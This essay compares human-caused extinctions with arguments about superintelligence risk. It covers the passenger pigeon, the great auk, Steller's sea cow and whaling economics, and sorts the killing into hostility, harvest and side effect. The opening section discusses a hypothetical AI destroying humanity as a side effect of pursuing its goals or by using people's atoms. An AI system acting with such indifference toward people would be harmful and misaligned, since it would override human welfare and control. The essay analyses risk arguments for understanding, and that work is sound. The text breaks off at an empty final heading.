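# Habitat loss, hunting and accident as causes of extinction, and what they suggest about a superintelligence

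## How people cause extinctions, and why AI writers cite them

Over the past five hundred years people have driven hundreds of recorded species extinct, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite that history as a warning. Their argument usually starts with ants. People do not hate ants, but they destroy ants' nests when they want the ground for a road or a house. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task that matters for power, might likewise destroy humanity without hating anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger, wrote in the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version with ants in October 2015.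 "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, adding that if someone is running a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, it is "too bad for the ants".

Yudkowsky's chapter is older than its publication date suggests, since a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) was ready by 31 August 2006. Hawking made his remark about ants in written answers to Reddit users, which UPI (2015) reported on 8 October. Four days later, Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher had written that classes on AI kept ending in "The Terminator Conversation" because students had read that Hawking believed in evil machines. Hawking replied that the media often misrepresent such warnings. So he was using the ants to correct the idea that the danger depends on machines hating people.

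Others have used the same image with small changes. Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute had Hawking on its scientific advisory board, tells the story of the hydroelectric plant in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. Elon Musk once thought an AI would treat people like house cats, according to the journalist Kara Swisher, but later switched to anthills. He explains the switch in a conversation with Swisher, which Tony transcribes in *Elon Musk Podcast*: "You don't hate ants. You're just building a road." Musk added that this was "a risk not a prediction". The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris points out in *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us* (2016) that people sometimes take pains to step over ants on the pavement, but annihilate them "without a qualm" when they want to put up a building.

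A species that people have wiped out is a better example for an argument about extinction than ants, which are still abundant. Tegmark (2023) uses the West African black rhino in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. People drove it extinct, Tegmark writes, because they were smarter than the rhinos and "had different goals for how to use their habitats and horns", not because they were "rhino-haters". Tegmark expects that if a superintelligence ends humanity, it will most likely do so in the same way, as a "banal side effect".

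Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, uses the same history to make a related argument about power, which he calls the gorilla problem. He argues that people dominate the planet because of their intelligence, so the fate of gorillas now depends on people, and the fate of people might come to depend on something more intelligent. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), finds this reasoning "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people do build AI. The gorilla problem is about who would be in control, while the ant argument assumes that the stronger party is in control and is about what motive it would need to destroy the weaker one. The history of extinction provides a good deal of evidence on that second question.

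### What counts as extinct

Johnson, in *Past and future decline and extinction of species*, divides the extinctions people have caused into three waves. In the first, between about 60,000 and 10,000 years ago, mammoths, ground sloths, giant kangaroos and many other large animals vanished after people reached their continents, probably because people hunted them. The second came when voyagers settled the oceanic islands, and at least 1,000 bird species disappeared from the Pacific alone. The third began around 1500 and is still growing. Johnson counts 711 vertebrates known or presumed extinct since then, including 181 birds and 113 mammals, along with almost 600 invertebrates and about as many plants. The actual losses among invertebrates and plants are certainly far higher, since biologists have never studied most of those species.

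Counts like these for animals come from the Red List, the register of extinction risk that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains. A species counts as extinct only when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", according to the Northern Territory Government's *IUCN categories*. Surveyors must have searched its known and expected habitat exhaustively, throughout its historic range, at the right times of day and year, and for long enough to suit its life cycle. Before the 1990s the IUCN had a cruder rule, under which fifty years without a sighting could be enough. Discover's *How Do We Know When a Species Is Extinct?* describes the change and the case of a storm petrel, a small seabird, that reappeared after people thought it was extinct.

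This caution delays formal listing. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, notes that species are typically listed as extinct some time after they die out. To account for this delay, the IUCN has flagged some species as "possibly extinct" since 2008. The word "extinct" is also used more loosely. A species can be locally extinct while it survives elsewhere, or "functionally" extinct when it is too rare to play its former role in an ecosystem. The Red List doesn't count either as extinct.

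A species is "extinct in the wild" when it survives only in captivity, in cultivation, or as a naturalised population well outside its old range. This is the only kind of extinction that people can sometimes reverse. Hunters had killed off the wild Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, by the early 1970s, but conservationists later released descendants of animals kept in zoos and private collections. *How sei whales and Arabian oryx came back from the brink* (Euronews, December 2026) covers the species' recovery.

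"Threatened" is a much larger class, and a threatened species is still alive. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any species that the Red List classifies as vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered. Johnson describes the requirement for critically endangered as some combination of a tiny population (250 adults or fewer), a tiny range (ten square kilometres or less) and a decline fast enough to guarantee extinction within decades.

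Akçakaya and colleagues report that 48,646 of the 172,620 species assessed as of 2025 were threatened. Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026) reports that the number assessed had reached 175,909 by July 2026, and that the update confirmed the extinction of five marsupials. A Serbian news report from December, *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026), gives 50,633 threatened species, up from 40,084 in 2021. Not all of that increase reflects new danger. The threatened share was 28% in both 2025 and December 2026, so at least the latest rise owes a lot to the IUCN having assessed more species.

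The Red List also covers animals unevenly. Vertebrates make up 38% of assessed species and invertebrates only 17%, although the great majority of animal species are invertebrates. Its evidence about how people treat other animals therefore mostly concerns vertebrates.

### The five drivers

Conservation biologists sort the human pressures that directly reduce a species into five classes, which they call drivers.

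- Land or sea use change: planters fell a rainforest, and the orangutans that lived in it lose their food and shelter.
- Exploitation, which means taking wild organisms for use: fishing crews catch sturgeon for caviar faster than the fish can breed.
- Pollution: fertiliser washes off fields into a lake, algae bloom and rot, and the fish run out of oxygen.
- Invasive species, which people have moved to a new place where they harm native ones: rats get ashore from a ship and eat the eggs of birds that nest on the ground.
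- Climate change: rising seas and storms swept the plants off the low coral island where the Bramble Cay melomys lived, and in February 2019 a headline in Fortune called this Australian rodent the first mammal that climate change had driven extinct.

Habitat loss means the conversion or degradation of the place where a species lives, mostly for farming. It makes up most of the first driver.

Johnson sees indirect causes behind these drivers, such as population growth, rising consumption and global trade, which explain why the direct pressures keep growing. The drivers also work together. A species that hunters have made rare has fewer populations left to withstand a fire or a drought, so the cause that finally kills it off may differ from the one that caused most of its decline. Assessors often cannot identify a cause. Akçakaya and colleagues remark that it is often easier to establish that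 a species is threatened than why, which is a reason to be wary of any confident percentage for "extinctions due to hunting".

### Hostility, harvest and side effect

The drivers on this list don't directly show people's motives. Exploitation looks like hostility because it involves deliberate killing, and habitat loss looks like indifference, but counting the species lost to each driver can't by itself settle which model of a superintelligence the record supports.

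Drivers of extinction such as hunting and habitat loss describe what happened to a species, so they don't establish what people wanted. A cod fisherman deliberately kills thousands of animals a day but has nothing against cod. People have also drained marshes to get rid of the mosquitoes that bred there, which is habitat loss with a hostile motive. One act can also involve different motives towards different animals. For example, a farmer who sprays a field wants to kill the beetles and may never think of the bird that eats them.

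The terms hostility, harvest and side effect work better. Hostility is wanting a being dead or gone, either as an end in itself or because it is in the way. A householder who poisons a wasps' nest over the back door is hostile to the wasps in this sense, even without strong feelings about them. Harvest is killing a being in order to use it, without wanting its species to vanish, as when someone catches a trout for supper. A side effect is harm that serves no purpose of the person who causes it, whether or not they foresee it, as when someone driving home hits moths with the windscreen.

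Two thought experiments usually settle unclear cases. First, suppose the animal had escaped unharmed. The driver would lose nothing, the angler would go without supper, and the householder would still have wasps. Second, suppose the animal had never been there. This would make no difference to the driver, but the angler would be worse off and the householder better off.

By this test, the AI writers' examples describe different kinds of harm. Hawking's flooded anthill is a side effect, since the dam would produce just as much electricity if every ant got out alive. Musk's road is too, because the builder wants the ground and would not care if the colony survived under the asphalt. Yudkowsky's line about atoms describes a harvest, since an AI that takes people apart for material has a use for them and would have slightly less to work with if they had never existed. Tegmark's rhinos fit both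 categories, because habitat loss is a side effect and taking horn is a harvest, but the conclusion he draws a few lines later mentions only the side effect. Harris's example is harder to classify. When the ants' "presence seriously conflicts with one of our goals", the problem might be the site they occupy or the ants themselves, and in the second case the builder is hostile to them.

Writers who want to rule out hatred as a motive tend not to notice the difference between using a victim and harming it as a side effect. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) illustrates lethal indifference with pigs, which people keep in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave them. Two sentences later, it uses an anthill in the path of a motorway. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* opens with Yudkowsky's line that an AI could use the atoms in our bodies for something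 else. It then describes a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys humanity "as a side-effect", by consuming resources people need to live. Hawking also expected an advanced AI to gather resources for whatever goal it had, and warned of trouble for the people who lost them. That is much closer to habitat loss than to people being turned into paperclips.

Indifference means giving no weight to a being's survival. An indifferent agent may kill beings by harvesting them or as a side effect of something else, but neither kind of killing proves indifference. A driver who hits a deer on a dark road may be upset for days. Harris's pedestrian, who steps over ants, gives them some weight, but not enough to move a building for their sake.

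### What to ask of each case

The people who cause an extinction may want different things, as when a poacher and a cattle farmer wipe out the same rhino population.

People who drive a species to extinction don't always need the animals dead. Wardens sometimes sedate a rhino and remove its horn to make the animal worthless to poachers. Poachers could take the horn the same way, but killing the rhino is quicker. Where the killing is only convenient or accidental, a fairly easy change of method might have saved the species, so it is worth finding out whether anyone tried it.

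People have caused many harmful side effects without knowing it. In the version of the dam story that Scientific American printed, the manager does know, because he or she finds the anthill just before turning on the water that drowns the ants. But before the IUCN began listing species by their risk of extinction in the early 1960s, a hunter or settler might have had no way to tell a local shortage from the end of a species. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a well-meaning AI could similarly do terrible harm simply because it did not know what people value.

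The last question is whether people stopped when the animal became scarce, and the answer should depend on which of the three motives they had. As an animal gets rarer, a harvester has to work harder for each one, which may end the hunt while some are still alive, unless the price also rises. To someone hostile, scarcity means the job is nearly done. Where the deaths are a side effect, scarcity changes nothing, because the last hectare of forest yields as much timber as the first, however few frogs are left in it.

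## The passenger pigeon, the great auk and Steller's sea cow

Hunters had killed the last of Steller's sea cows by about 1768, the last great auks by the middle of the nineteenth century and the last wild passenger pigeons by the early twentieth. Nearly all of them hunted for meat, fat, feathers or, at the very end, skins to stuff. These species are the usual examples of extinction by harvest, and mostly with good reason. But biologists still argue over how much of the damage hunting did, because people were also cutting down the pigeon's forests and killing the sea otters on which the sea cow's food supply may have depended.

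### The passenger pigeon

The passenger pigeon lived in the forests of eastern North America and travelled in enormous flocks, feeding on acorns and beechnuts and moving on when they ran out. Alexander Wilson, a Scottish-born ornithologist, watched one flock pass over Kentucky in about 1810 and estimated its size. He took it to be a mile wide, and it flew by for four hours at roughly a mile a minute, which made it 240 miles long. Allowing three birds to the square yard, he calculated that it held 2,230,272,000 pigeons. Wilson was guessing at the density, so his figure is much less precise than it looks, but it is of the same order as the usual estimate for the whole species. Murray, Soares and colleagues (2017), in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity*, give that estimate as 3 to 5 billion birds before the decline.

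The pigeons bred in crowds too. A. W. Schorger, the bird's main historian, estimated that 136 million of them nested across 850 square miles of Wisconsin in 1871. Each pair laid a single egg. Crowding protected the young from hawks and foxes, which could eat only a limited number in the few weeks before the young could fly, but it made the pigeons very easy for people to hunt.

Native Americans and settlers had always hunted pigeons for food, mostly close to home. The railways and the telegraph turned pigeon hunting into an industry. A nesting lasted little more than a month, and in earlier times it was usually over before many outsiders could reach it. By the 1870s a station agent who heard of one would wire the news to dealers, and professional netters, who followed the pigeons from state to state, could arrive within days. They baited a cleared patch of ground with grain or salt, tethered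 a live decoy to draw a flock down, and sprang a net over it. They knocked the fat young birds out of the nests with poles, or cut down the trees. Trains carried the catch in barrels to Chicago, New York and other cities, where pigeon was cheap meat. Shooting clubs bought live birds as targets, and one tournament at Coney Island in 1881 used about 20,000.

The last very large passenger pigeon nesting formed near Petoskey, Michigan, in the spring of 1878. Writers often say that hunters killed 50,000 birds a day there for nearly five months, or about 7.5 million in all. Five months seems too long for a nesting, and dealers and conservationists were disputing the totals within a year, but even the dealers admitted that the number killed was enormous. Michigan already had a law against netting and shooting close to a nesting. Henry Roney, a campaigner from Saginaw, went to Petoskey to get it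 enforced and brought a few cases, but the netters carried on.

Other states had done less to protect the pigeon, and Massachusetts had protected the netters instead, with an 1848 law that made it an offence to frighten pigeons away from the nets. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio Senate rejected the need for a bill to protect the bird because "no ordinary destruction can lessen them". That view was more reasonable than it looks now, because the flocks went wherever the nuts were. A district might see millions of pigeons one spring and none for years afterwards, so a hunter who found the woods empty had good reason to think that the birds were somewhere else. Some people still thought so after there were no birds left, and said that the pigeons had moved to South America.

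The nestings of the early 1880s were smaller, and netters broke up most of those as well. By the 1890s people were seeing pigeons in dozens or one at a time. In 1897 Michigan legislators considered a ten-year ban on killing them, and in 1900 Congress passed the Lacey Act, which outlawed interstate trade in illegally killed game. In March 1900 a boy in Pike County, Ohio, shot one of the last confirmed wild birds. The few captive pigeons bred poorly, and the last, Martha, died in Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

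Hunting on this scale looks sufficient by itself to have caused the extinction. It is still puzzling that billions of birds left no surviving remnant, since netters would have had little reason to travel for birds that were thinly spread.

The remaining pigeons may have been unable to breed. David Blockstein and Harrison Tordoff argued in *Gone Forever* (1985) that netters had disrupted all the large nestings for so many years that hardly any young birds were joining the population. The population could then collapse as the adults died of old age, even if nobody shot the last of them. Small groups may also have done badly where people left them alone, because animals of some species survive or breed less well when there are few of them, which ecologists call an Allee effect. A pair nesting alone would have had no crowd to hide in, and a small flock may have been bad at finding food that was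 abundant in only a few places each year.

Enrique Bucher, in *The Causes of Extinction of the Passenger Pigeon* (1992), gave more importance to the loss of forest. Oaks and beeches fruit heavily only in some years, and in different years in different places. A flock of many millions therefore needed a vast area of woodland to find one district each spring with enough nuts on the ground, and settlers were clearing that woodland throughout the nineteenth century. But pigeon numbers fell from at least many millions to almost none in about thirty years, and a good deal of nut-bearing forest was still standing at the end, surely enough for some thousands of birds. Clearing can explain a decline, but Bucher's explanation of the extinction also depends on the bird's need for huge flocks, and by the 1870s netters were the main cause of those flocks breaking up.

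Geneticists have asked whether the population was stable before commercial hunting began. In *Drastic Population Fluctuations Explain the Rapid Extinction of the Passenger Pigeon* (2014), Chih-Ming Hung and colleagues read DNA from the toes of museum specimens. A pigeon inherits one copy of most of its genome from each parent. The two copies differ more in a species that has long been numerous than in one that has been scarce, because they usually trace back to a more distant common ancestor and have had longer to build up differences. The passenger pigeon's copies were surprisingly alike. Hung and colleagues calculated an "effective" population, meaning the size of an idealised population with the same diversity, of about 330,000, which is around a ten-thousandth of the number of birds alive in the early nineteenth century. They inferred that the species had repeatedly boomed and crashed,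 probably with the supply of acorns, and that commercial hunting may have coincided with a natural decline.

Murray and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They analysed 41 mitochondrial genomes (the small, separate genome that animals inherit from their mothers) and four full nuclear genomes from passenger pigeons, and compared them with the genomes of two band-tailed pigeons, the closest living relative. Inferences like Hung's rely on the assumption that natural selection leaves most of the genome alone. That assumption fails in a population of billions, because selection becomes efficient enough to act on very slight advantages and disadvantages. When a useful mutation spreads through the species, the DNA on either side of it spreads too and replaces the variants other birds had there. When selection removes a harmful mutation, the neighbouring variants go with it. An enormous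 population can lose most of its diversity this way over thousands of generations. The passenger pigeon's loss was worst where recombination, the reshuffling of DNA between the two copies of a chromosome, is rare, as this explanation predicts.

On this reading, the pigeon's low genetic diversity resulted from its huge numbers and is no evidence of past crashes, which removes one reason to blame the hunters less. Revive & Restore, an organisation that hopes to recreate the bird and employs one of the paper's authors, wrote in 2017 that the species had been abundant for tens of thousands of years before people hunted it "down to the very last bird". But we can't tell from the genomes whether the last birds died from hunting or from being too few, since a species that had numbered in the billions for so long might well have come to depend on those numbers. According to the journal's summary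 of the work by Murray and colleagues, low diversity also gave the pigeon few ways to respond to human pressure. That may be so, but thirty years is only a handful of pigeon generations, and it is hard to believe that a more diverse bird would have evolved a defence against nets in that time.

The netters wanted passenger pigeons to sell, and would have been glad to find as many the following year. Some farmers wanted the pigeons gone, because a flock could strip a newly sown field, but farmers protecting their grain did only a small part of the killing. Any deaths from clearing the forest were a side effect.

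### The great auk

The great auk was a flightless, black-and-white seabird of the North Atlantic. Sailors called it a penguin long before they gave that name to the unrelated birds of the southern hemisphere. It swam quickly but moved slowly on the few islands where it bred. It laid one egg a year and did not lay another if that one was lost.

People had eaten great auks since prehistory, but they hunted them on a much larger scale after 1497, when Europeans discovered the fishing grounds off Newfoundland. Fleets of 300 to 400 ships came every year to what was probably the most crowded part of the bird's range, according to *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* (Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2019). The auks gave the crews fresh meat that they did not have to bring from Europe. The French explorer Jacques Cartier stopped at Funk Island,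 off Newfoundland, in 1534 and remarked on how marvellously fat the birds were. Around 1620 the English sea captain Richard Whitbourne described how men drove them up a plank into the boats by the hundred, and wrote that it was as if God had made such a harmless creature to feed sailors.

Funk Island has no trees, so men who landed there to boil great auks used other auks, which were rich in fat, as fuel for the fire. In the late eighteenth century merchants began to buy the feathers for bedding, and crews spent whole summers on the island doing nothing but killing auks for their feathers.

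George Cartwright, a trader in Labrador, warned in his journal in 1785 that unless somebody stopped the feather crews, "the whole breed will be diminished to almost nothing". The authorities in Newfoundland banned killing great auks for their feathers and had some offenders flogged in public, but they still let fishermen kill the birds for food and bait. By about 1800 the Funk Island colony was gone.

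As the bird became rare, museums and private collectors began paying for skins and eggs. In 1830 a volcanic eruption off Iceland sank the rocky islet that held the main remaining colony, and the survivors moved to Eldey, a rock closer to the mainland and easier to reach by boat. Collectors' agents took most of them over the following years. In June 1844 fishermen landed on Eldey to fill a dealer's order, found a single pair and killed both. One of the fishermen later said that his bird flapped its wings as he took it by the neck. "He made no cry. I strangled him," he said, in a passage reprinted in *When dates disagree* (Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues, 2026). The buyers then lost track of the skins. *An ‛Aukward’ Tale* (Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) describes a DNA search for them among the stuffed auks in the world's museums, which found the male in Brussels.

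Scarcity is much of what attracts a collector, who wants a specimen before the species vanishes. When auks became hard to find, people who wanted meat could eat a different bird, and feather merchants could buy goose down. But for collectors, the last few auks were worth a dangerous landing on Eldey that no one would have made for the meat.

At least one of the last auks seems to have been killed out of hostility, since the people who killed it had no use for its body. Snyderman and colleagues mention that at about the same time, people on St Kilda, a remote Scottish archipelago, took a great auk for a witch who had raised a storm. By the usual account, they beat it to death.

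The pair on Eldey were the last confirmed great auks, but others may have outlived them. The IUCN accepts a sighting off Newfoundland in 1852 as probably genuine. Snyderman and colleagues gathered 143 historical sightings, graded them by reliability and used a statistical model to estimate when the species died out from how the sightings tailed off. Their estimates are 1851 for the eastern side of the Atlantic and 1860 for the western side, although the error ranges overlap a great deal. If some birds did survive longer in the west, it may be because collectors visited Iceland far more often.

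Fishermen and feather merchants clearly killed a great many great auks, and Thomas and colleagues found no genetic sign that the species was already in long decline. A changing climate might have weakened it earlier, since archaeologists find fewer and fewer auk bones in Britain and Scandinavia over the past 2,000 years, and nobody has explained why. Thomas and colleagues assembled the mitochondrial genomes of 41 great auks from across the range, from about 15,000 to about 170 years old. A species in long decline loses genetic variety, and related birds become confined to separate pockets, but the genomes showed no sign of either. Only two of the 41 birds had identical sequences, and the later birds were as varied as the earlier ones.

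This evidence is weaker than it sounds, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, because a fast collapse leaves almost no trace in the DNA of a long-lived bird. Studies of the moa and the huia, two birds that people wiped out in New Zealand, found no sign of decline either. So the genomes are evidence against a slow decline over thousands of years, but they can't show whether the final collapse began before or after the fishing fleets arrived.

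The simulations bear more directly on hunting. Thomas and colleagues modelled populations of two million and six million birds and asked how large a yearly catch would wipe them out within 350 years. They repeated each simulation many times, since chance affects how many birds breed and die. For a population of two million, and with hunters also taking 5% of the eggs, the results were:

| Birds killed each year | Share of the original population | Runs that ended in extinction |
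|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 9% | none |
| 200,000 | 10% | 79% |
| 210,000 | 10.5% | all |

The threshold is so sharp because the simulated hunters took the same number of birds every year, however few were left. Once a fixed catch exceeds what the survivors can replace, the shortfall grows each year. Real crews would have caught fewer auks as the colonies shrank, so the model is too harsh in that respect. But the auks kept returning to the same few islands, where the last hundred were not much harder to catch than the first. The other assumptions strongly favour the birds, because every adult breeds every year, every egg succeeds, and a chick survives even if hunters kill its parents. When Thomas and colleagues substituted the death rates of the razorbill, the auk's closest living relative, the safe catch from two million birds dropped to about 40,000. That is probably too low, because a razorbill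 can lay a second egg if it loses the first.

One recorded hunt suggests that the fleets could have killed 210,000 auks a year. Two fishing vessels off Funk Island took about 1,000 in half an hour. If each of 400 ships had hunted at that rate for just half an hour a year, they would have killed 200,000. Nobody knows how typical that rate was, but the ships fished there for three centuries, and the calculation leaves out both the feather crews and the birds that drowned in fishing nets. Thomas and colleagues conclude that hunting alone was very likely enough to cause the extinction, though they say they have not proved that it was the only cause.

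### Steller's sea cow

In November 1741, a ship commanded by Vitus Bering ran aground on an uninhabited island in the North Pacific, now called Bering Island, while returning to Siberia from Alaska. Georg Steller, the expedition's naturalist, saw what he took for logs floating offshore, then heard them breathing. They were sea cows, relatives of the manatee and the dugong, up to 30 feet long and weighing about ten tonnes. They grazed on kelp in shallow water, could not dive, and had no fear of people. Turpeinen (2025), in *The 30-foot sea cow quickly hunted to extinction*, describes Steller wading out at high tide to stroke their backs.

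Of the 77 men in the crew, 46 survived the nine months on the island, many of them thanks to sea cow meat. One animal could feed them all for a month, and The Atlantic (2017) reports that Steller compared its fat to the best Dutch butter. He noticed that when the men harpooned one sea cow, others formed a circle around it, and that a male came back day after day to the beach where his dead mate lay. Steller went home hoping that the sea cow would prevent famine in Kamchatka, the poor peninsula from which the expedition had sailed.

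The traders who followed came for sea otters, whose fur sold for very high prices in China. They stopped at Bering Island to fill barrels with sea cow meat for the journey further east. Bering's men had learned to harpoon the animals and haul them in on ropes, but according to Turpeinen, many of the traders just shot or speared them and relied on the waves to wash some of the bodies ashore.

Pyotr Yakovlev, a mining engineer who went to neighbouring Copper Island to look for ore, reported in 1755 that the sea cows there had already disappeared, and asked the authorities in Kamchatka to restrict the hunt. Nothing seems to have come of his request. Hunters killed the last known animal on Bering Island in about 1768, 27 years after Steller first saw one. Islanders later told a Swedish explorer that they had seen a sea cow as late as 1854. The zoologist Leonhard Stejneger questioned the two witnesses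 separately and concluded in *Investigations relating to the date of the extermination of Steller’s sea-cow* (Stejneger, 1884) that the animal was probably a female narwhal, based on how it had dived and spouted.

Few of the hunters can have known that they were wiping out a species. Turpeinen explains that naturalists of the time had no concept of extinction and believed that people could not remove a species from a divinely ordered world. When the sea cows disappeared, people commonly believed that they had retreated to some distant island, just as people later believed that the passenger pigeons had gone to South America. Yakovlev was unusual in treating the loss of the sea cows from one island as reason enough to save the herd on the next.

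The herd that Steller found was a remnant. Sea cows had once lived along the Pacific coast from Japan to Mexico. Fedor Sharko and colleagues sequenced the animal's genome, and *Steller's sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct* (2021) reports as little genetic variation as in the last woolly mammoths, which lived on an Arctic island. They inferred that the decline had started before people reached the Bering Sea. Campos and colleagues objected in *Steller's sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context* (2022) that all the DNA came from the Commander Islands, which include Bering and Copper Islands, and might therefore describe one isolated herd rather than the species. Geography also suggests that people were to blame. Estes, Burdin and Doak point out in *Sea otters, kelp forests, and the extinction of Steller's sea cow* (2016) that in 1741 sea cows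 were abundant in the one part of their old range where nobody lived.

There are two rival accounts of the final 27 years. Turvey and Risley (2006), in *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, argue that hunting was more than enough to wipe out the species. They started from Stejneger's reconstruction of how many crews had visited the islands up to 1762 and how many animals each would have killed, and used the dugong's life history to estimate how fast sea cows could breed. Black (2010), in *Sea Otters, Hunters, and Steller's Sea Cows*, gives the main figures. A herd of 1,500, Stejneger's estimate, could have withstood the loss of 17 animals a year, but the hunters killed about 123 a year, or seven times as many.

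At that rate, however, the sea cows would have died out by about 1756, twelve years before they actually did. Turvey and Risley therefore raised their estimate of the original herd to about 2,900. Black objects that the whole calculation uses estimates based on older estimates, and that Stejneger called his own records of the crews "very defective". Also, if the herd was nearly twice as large as first estimated, the sustainable catch was presumably nearly twice as large too, at around 33 animals. The hunters would then have taken closer to four times the sustainable catch than seven, which would still have been ruinous.

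Waste may have contributed more to the sea cow's extinction than the amount of meat people ate. If one animal fed Bering's surviving crew for a month, a crew of that size could have lived on twelve a year, well within the limit of 17. Several crews often wintered on the islands, and they took meat away with them, so avoiding waste might not have been enough to save the herd. But some sea cows drifted out to sea after traders shot them, and their meat was lost. Harpoons and ropes would have prevented many of those deaths.

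Estes and colleagues argue that the sea cow would have died out even if nobody had hunted it. Sea cows ate kelp, as do sea urchins, which sea otters eat. In the nearby Aleutian Islands, a healthy population has 12 to 15 otters per kilometre of shore. When the number falls below about six, the urchins multiply and strip the reef of kelp. Biologists watched this happen in the 1990s, when otter numbers crashed, probably because killer whales were eating them. Within about five to eight years, the kelp had thinned to a tenth of its former density. On the Commander Islands, traders reported taking 8,226 otters, only 25 of them after 1753, so hardly any were left by then. Estes and colleagues date the collapse of the kelp there to around 1750.

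To estimate how sea cows would respond to famine, they used the dugongs of Hervey Bay, Australia, which starved, stopped breeding or left after a mass loss of seagrass. They started with 1,500 sea cows in 1750 and applied death rates based on those dugongs. On average, one animal would have survived to 1768, and no run left more than six.

Both accounts fit the date of the extinction, so the date doesn't help us choose between them. Both also lack key evidence. Estes and colleagues point out that the presence of hungry hunters doesn't show how many sea cows they killed. But nobody recorded the state of the kelp in the 1750s either, and the starvation model is based on a different species in a warmer sea. The best evidence for a kelp collapse comes from much later. The reefs around Bering Island were bare in the 1970s, before the otters recovered, and kelp has covered them since the recovery.

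The evidence from Copper Island slightly favours hunting over famine. The island's sea cows were gone by 1755, only about five years after the supposed collapse of the kelp. Estes and colleagues calculate that famine would have had to kill 31% of the animals a year to wipe them out by 1768, and at that rate about one in six would still have been alive after five years. A harsher famine or emigration could explain the faster disappearance, but so could hunting by a few crews. The most likely explanation is that hunters killed most of the sea cows before famine could, and that the survivors would have starved anyway.

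London's Natural History Museum, in *Steller's sea cow*, calls the animal "an incidental victim of the international fur trade". That is true on either account, but in different senses. A trader who shot a sea cow to fill his barrels was harvesting it, even if he had come for otters. If Estes and colleagues are right, a trader who killed only otters also helped to exterminate the sea cows, as a side effect. He could not have known this, because biologists did not work out the link between otters, urchins and kelp until the 1970s.

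## Whales and the economics of hunting a species out

Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales between 1904 and 2000, according to a count cited in Clapham's *Managing Leviathan* (2016). No species of great whale died out, but some came very close. Trevor Branch, Koji Matsuoka and Tomio Miyashita estimated in 2004 that the number of Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 in 1905 to about 360 in 1973. The 1973 estimate is rough, with a range of 150 to 840, but even 840 would be less than 0.4% of the estimated 1905 population.

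Industrial whaling companies hunted whales to sell their oil and meat. They had nothing against whales and would have preferred more of them. Economists have worked out when it is profitable for such companies to kill the last animal, and whales were one of the cases they had in mind.

### The order in which whalers took them

Until the late nineteenth century, crews chased whales in rowing boats and threw harpoons by hand, so they took the slower kinds: right whales, bowheads, grays, humpbacks and sperm whales. Blue and fin whales were too fast. Steam engines and the explosive harpoon, which the Norwegian Svend Føyn developed, then let crews kill whales of any species.

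In 1904 another Norwegian, Carl Anton Larsen, opened a whaling station on South Georgia, an island on the edge of the Antarctic. According to Clapham, whalers there had killed more than 18,000 humpbacks by 1915, and the local stock was almost gone. They also killed more than 39,000 blue whales between 1904 and 1936, with the same result. From 1925 factory ships could haul whales up a slipway in the stern and process them at sea, so crews no longer had to stay near a shore station.

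Blue whales, the largest, yielded the most oil, so crews preferred them. As blue whales became scarce, the fleets turned to fin whales and killed more than a quarter of a million of them worldwide in the 1950s. They moved on to the smaller sei whale in the 1960s and to the minke, which earlier crews had rarely hunted, in the 1970s. They also hunted sperm whales throughout, and these made up almost half of the 700,000 whales killed in the 1960s.

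### What happens when anyone may hunt

The standard model of a hunted stock dates from 1954, when the economist H. Scott Gordon combined a simple account of fishing costs with the biologist M. B. Schaefer's account of how fish populations grow. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, set it out. Let $x$ be the number of whales and $K$ the number that the ocean would support if nobody hunted them. Each year the population grows by

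$$F(x) = r x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

where $r$ is the growth rate when whales are few and food is plentiful. This is called logistic growth. A small population adds few whales because it has few mothers, and a population close to $K$ adds few because food is short. The yearly increase is largest at half of $K$, where it equals $rK/4$, and hunters who take exactly that many each year get the maximum sustainable yield.

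The catch depends on how hard people hunt and how many whales there are to find:

$$h = qEx$$

Here $E$ is effort, say the number of days that ships spend hunting, and $q$ is the share of the whales that one ship catches in a day. If the population halves, so does a day's catch. Let each whale sell for $p$ and each ship-day cost $b$. The fleet's profit is then $pqEx - bE$. Where anyone may hunt, new ships join as long as there is a profit and leave when there is a loss, so the fleet stops changing when profit is zero. That happens at

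$$x = \frac{b}{pq}$$

which economists call the open-access equilibrium. Suppose that a ship-day costs £5,000, a whale sells for £10,000, and a ship in an untouched ocean of 200,000 whales catches two a day. Ships break even when they catch one whale every two days, which happens when 50,000 whales are left. If the price doubles, they carry on until 25,000 are left. No price, however high, brings the number down to zero, because the cost of finding a whale rises without limit as whales become scarce.

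The formula for $x$ doesn't include the breeding rate $r$, so a slow-breeding species and a fast-breeding one end up equally depleted if they cost the same to catch and sell for the same price. The breeding rate does determine how many ships the remaining whales can support.

Whaling companies probably depleted whales further than this formula suggests, because a factory ship is of little use for anything except whaling. Once a company had bought one, it could keep hunting as long as the catch covered fuel and wages, even if it would never cover the price of the ship. Clapham adds that heavy investment gives an industry a strong incentive to deny that the stock it hunts is declining.

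### What a single owner would do

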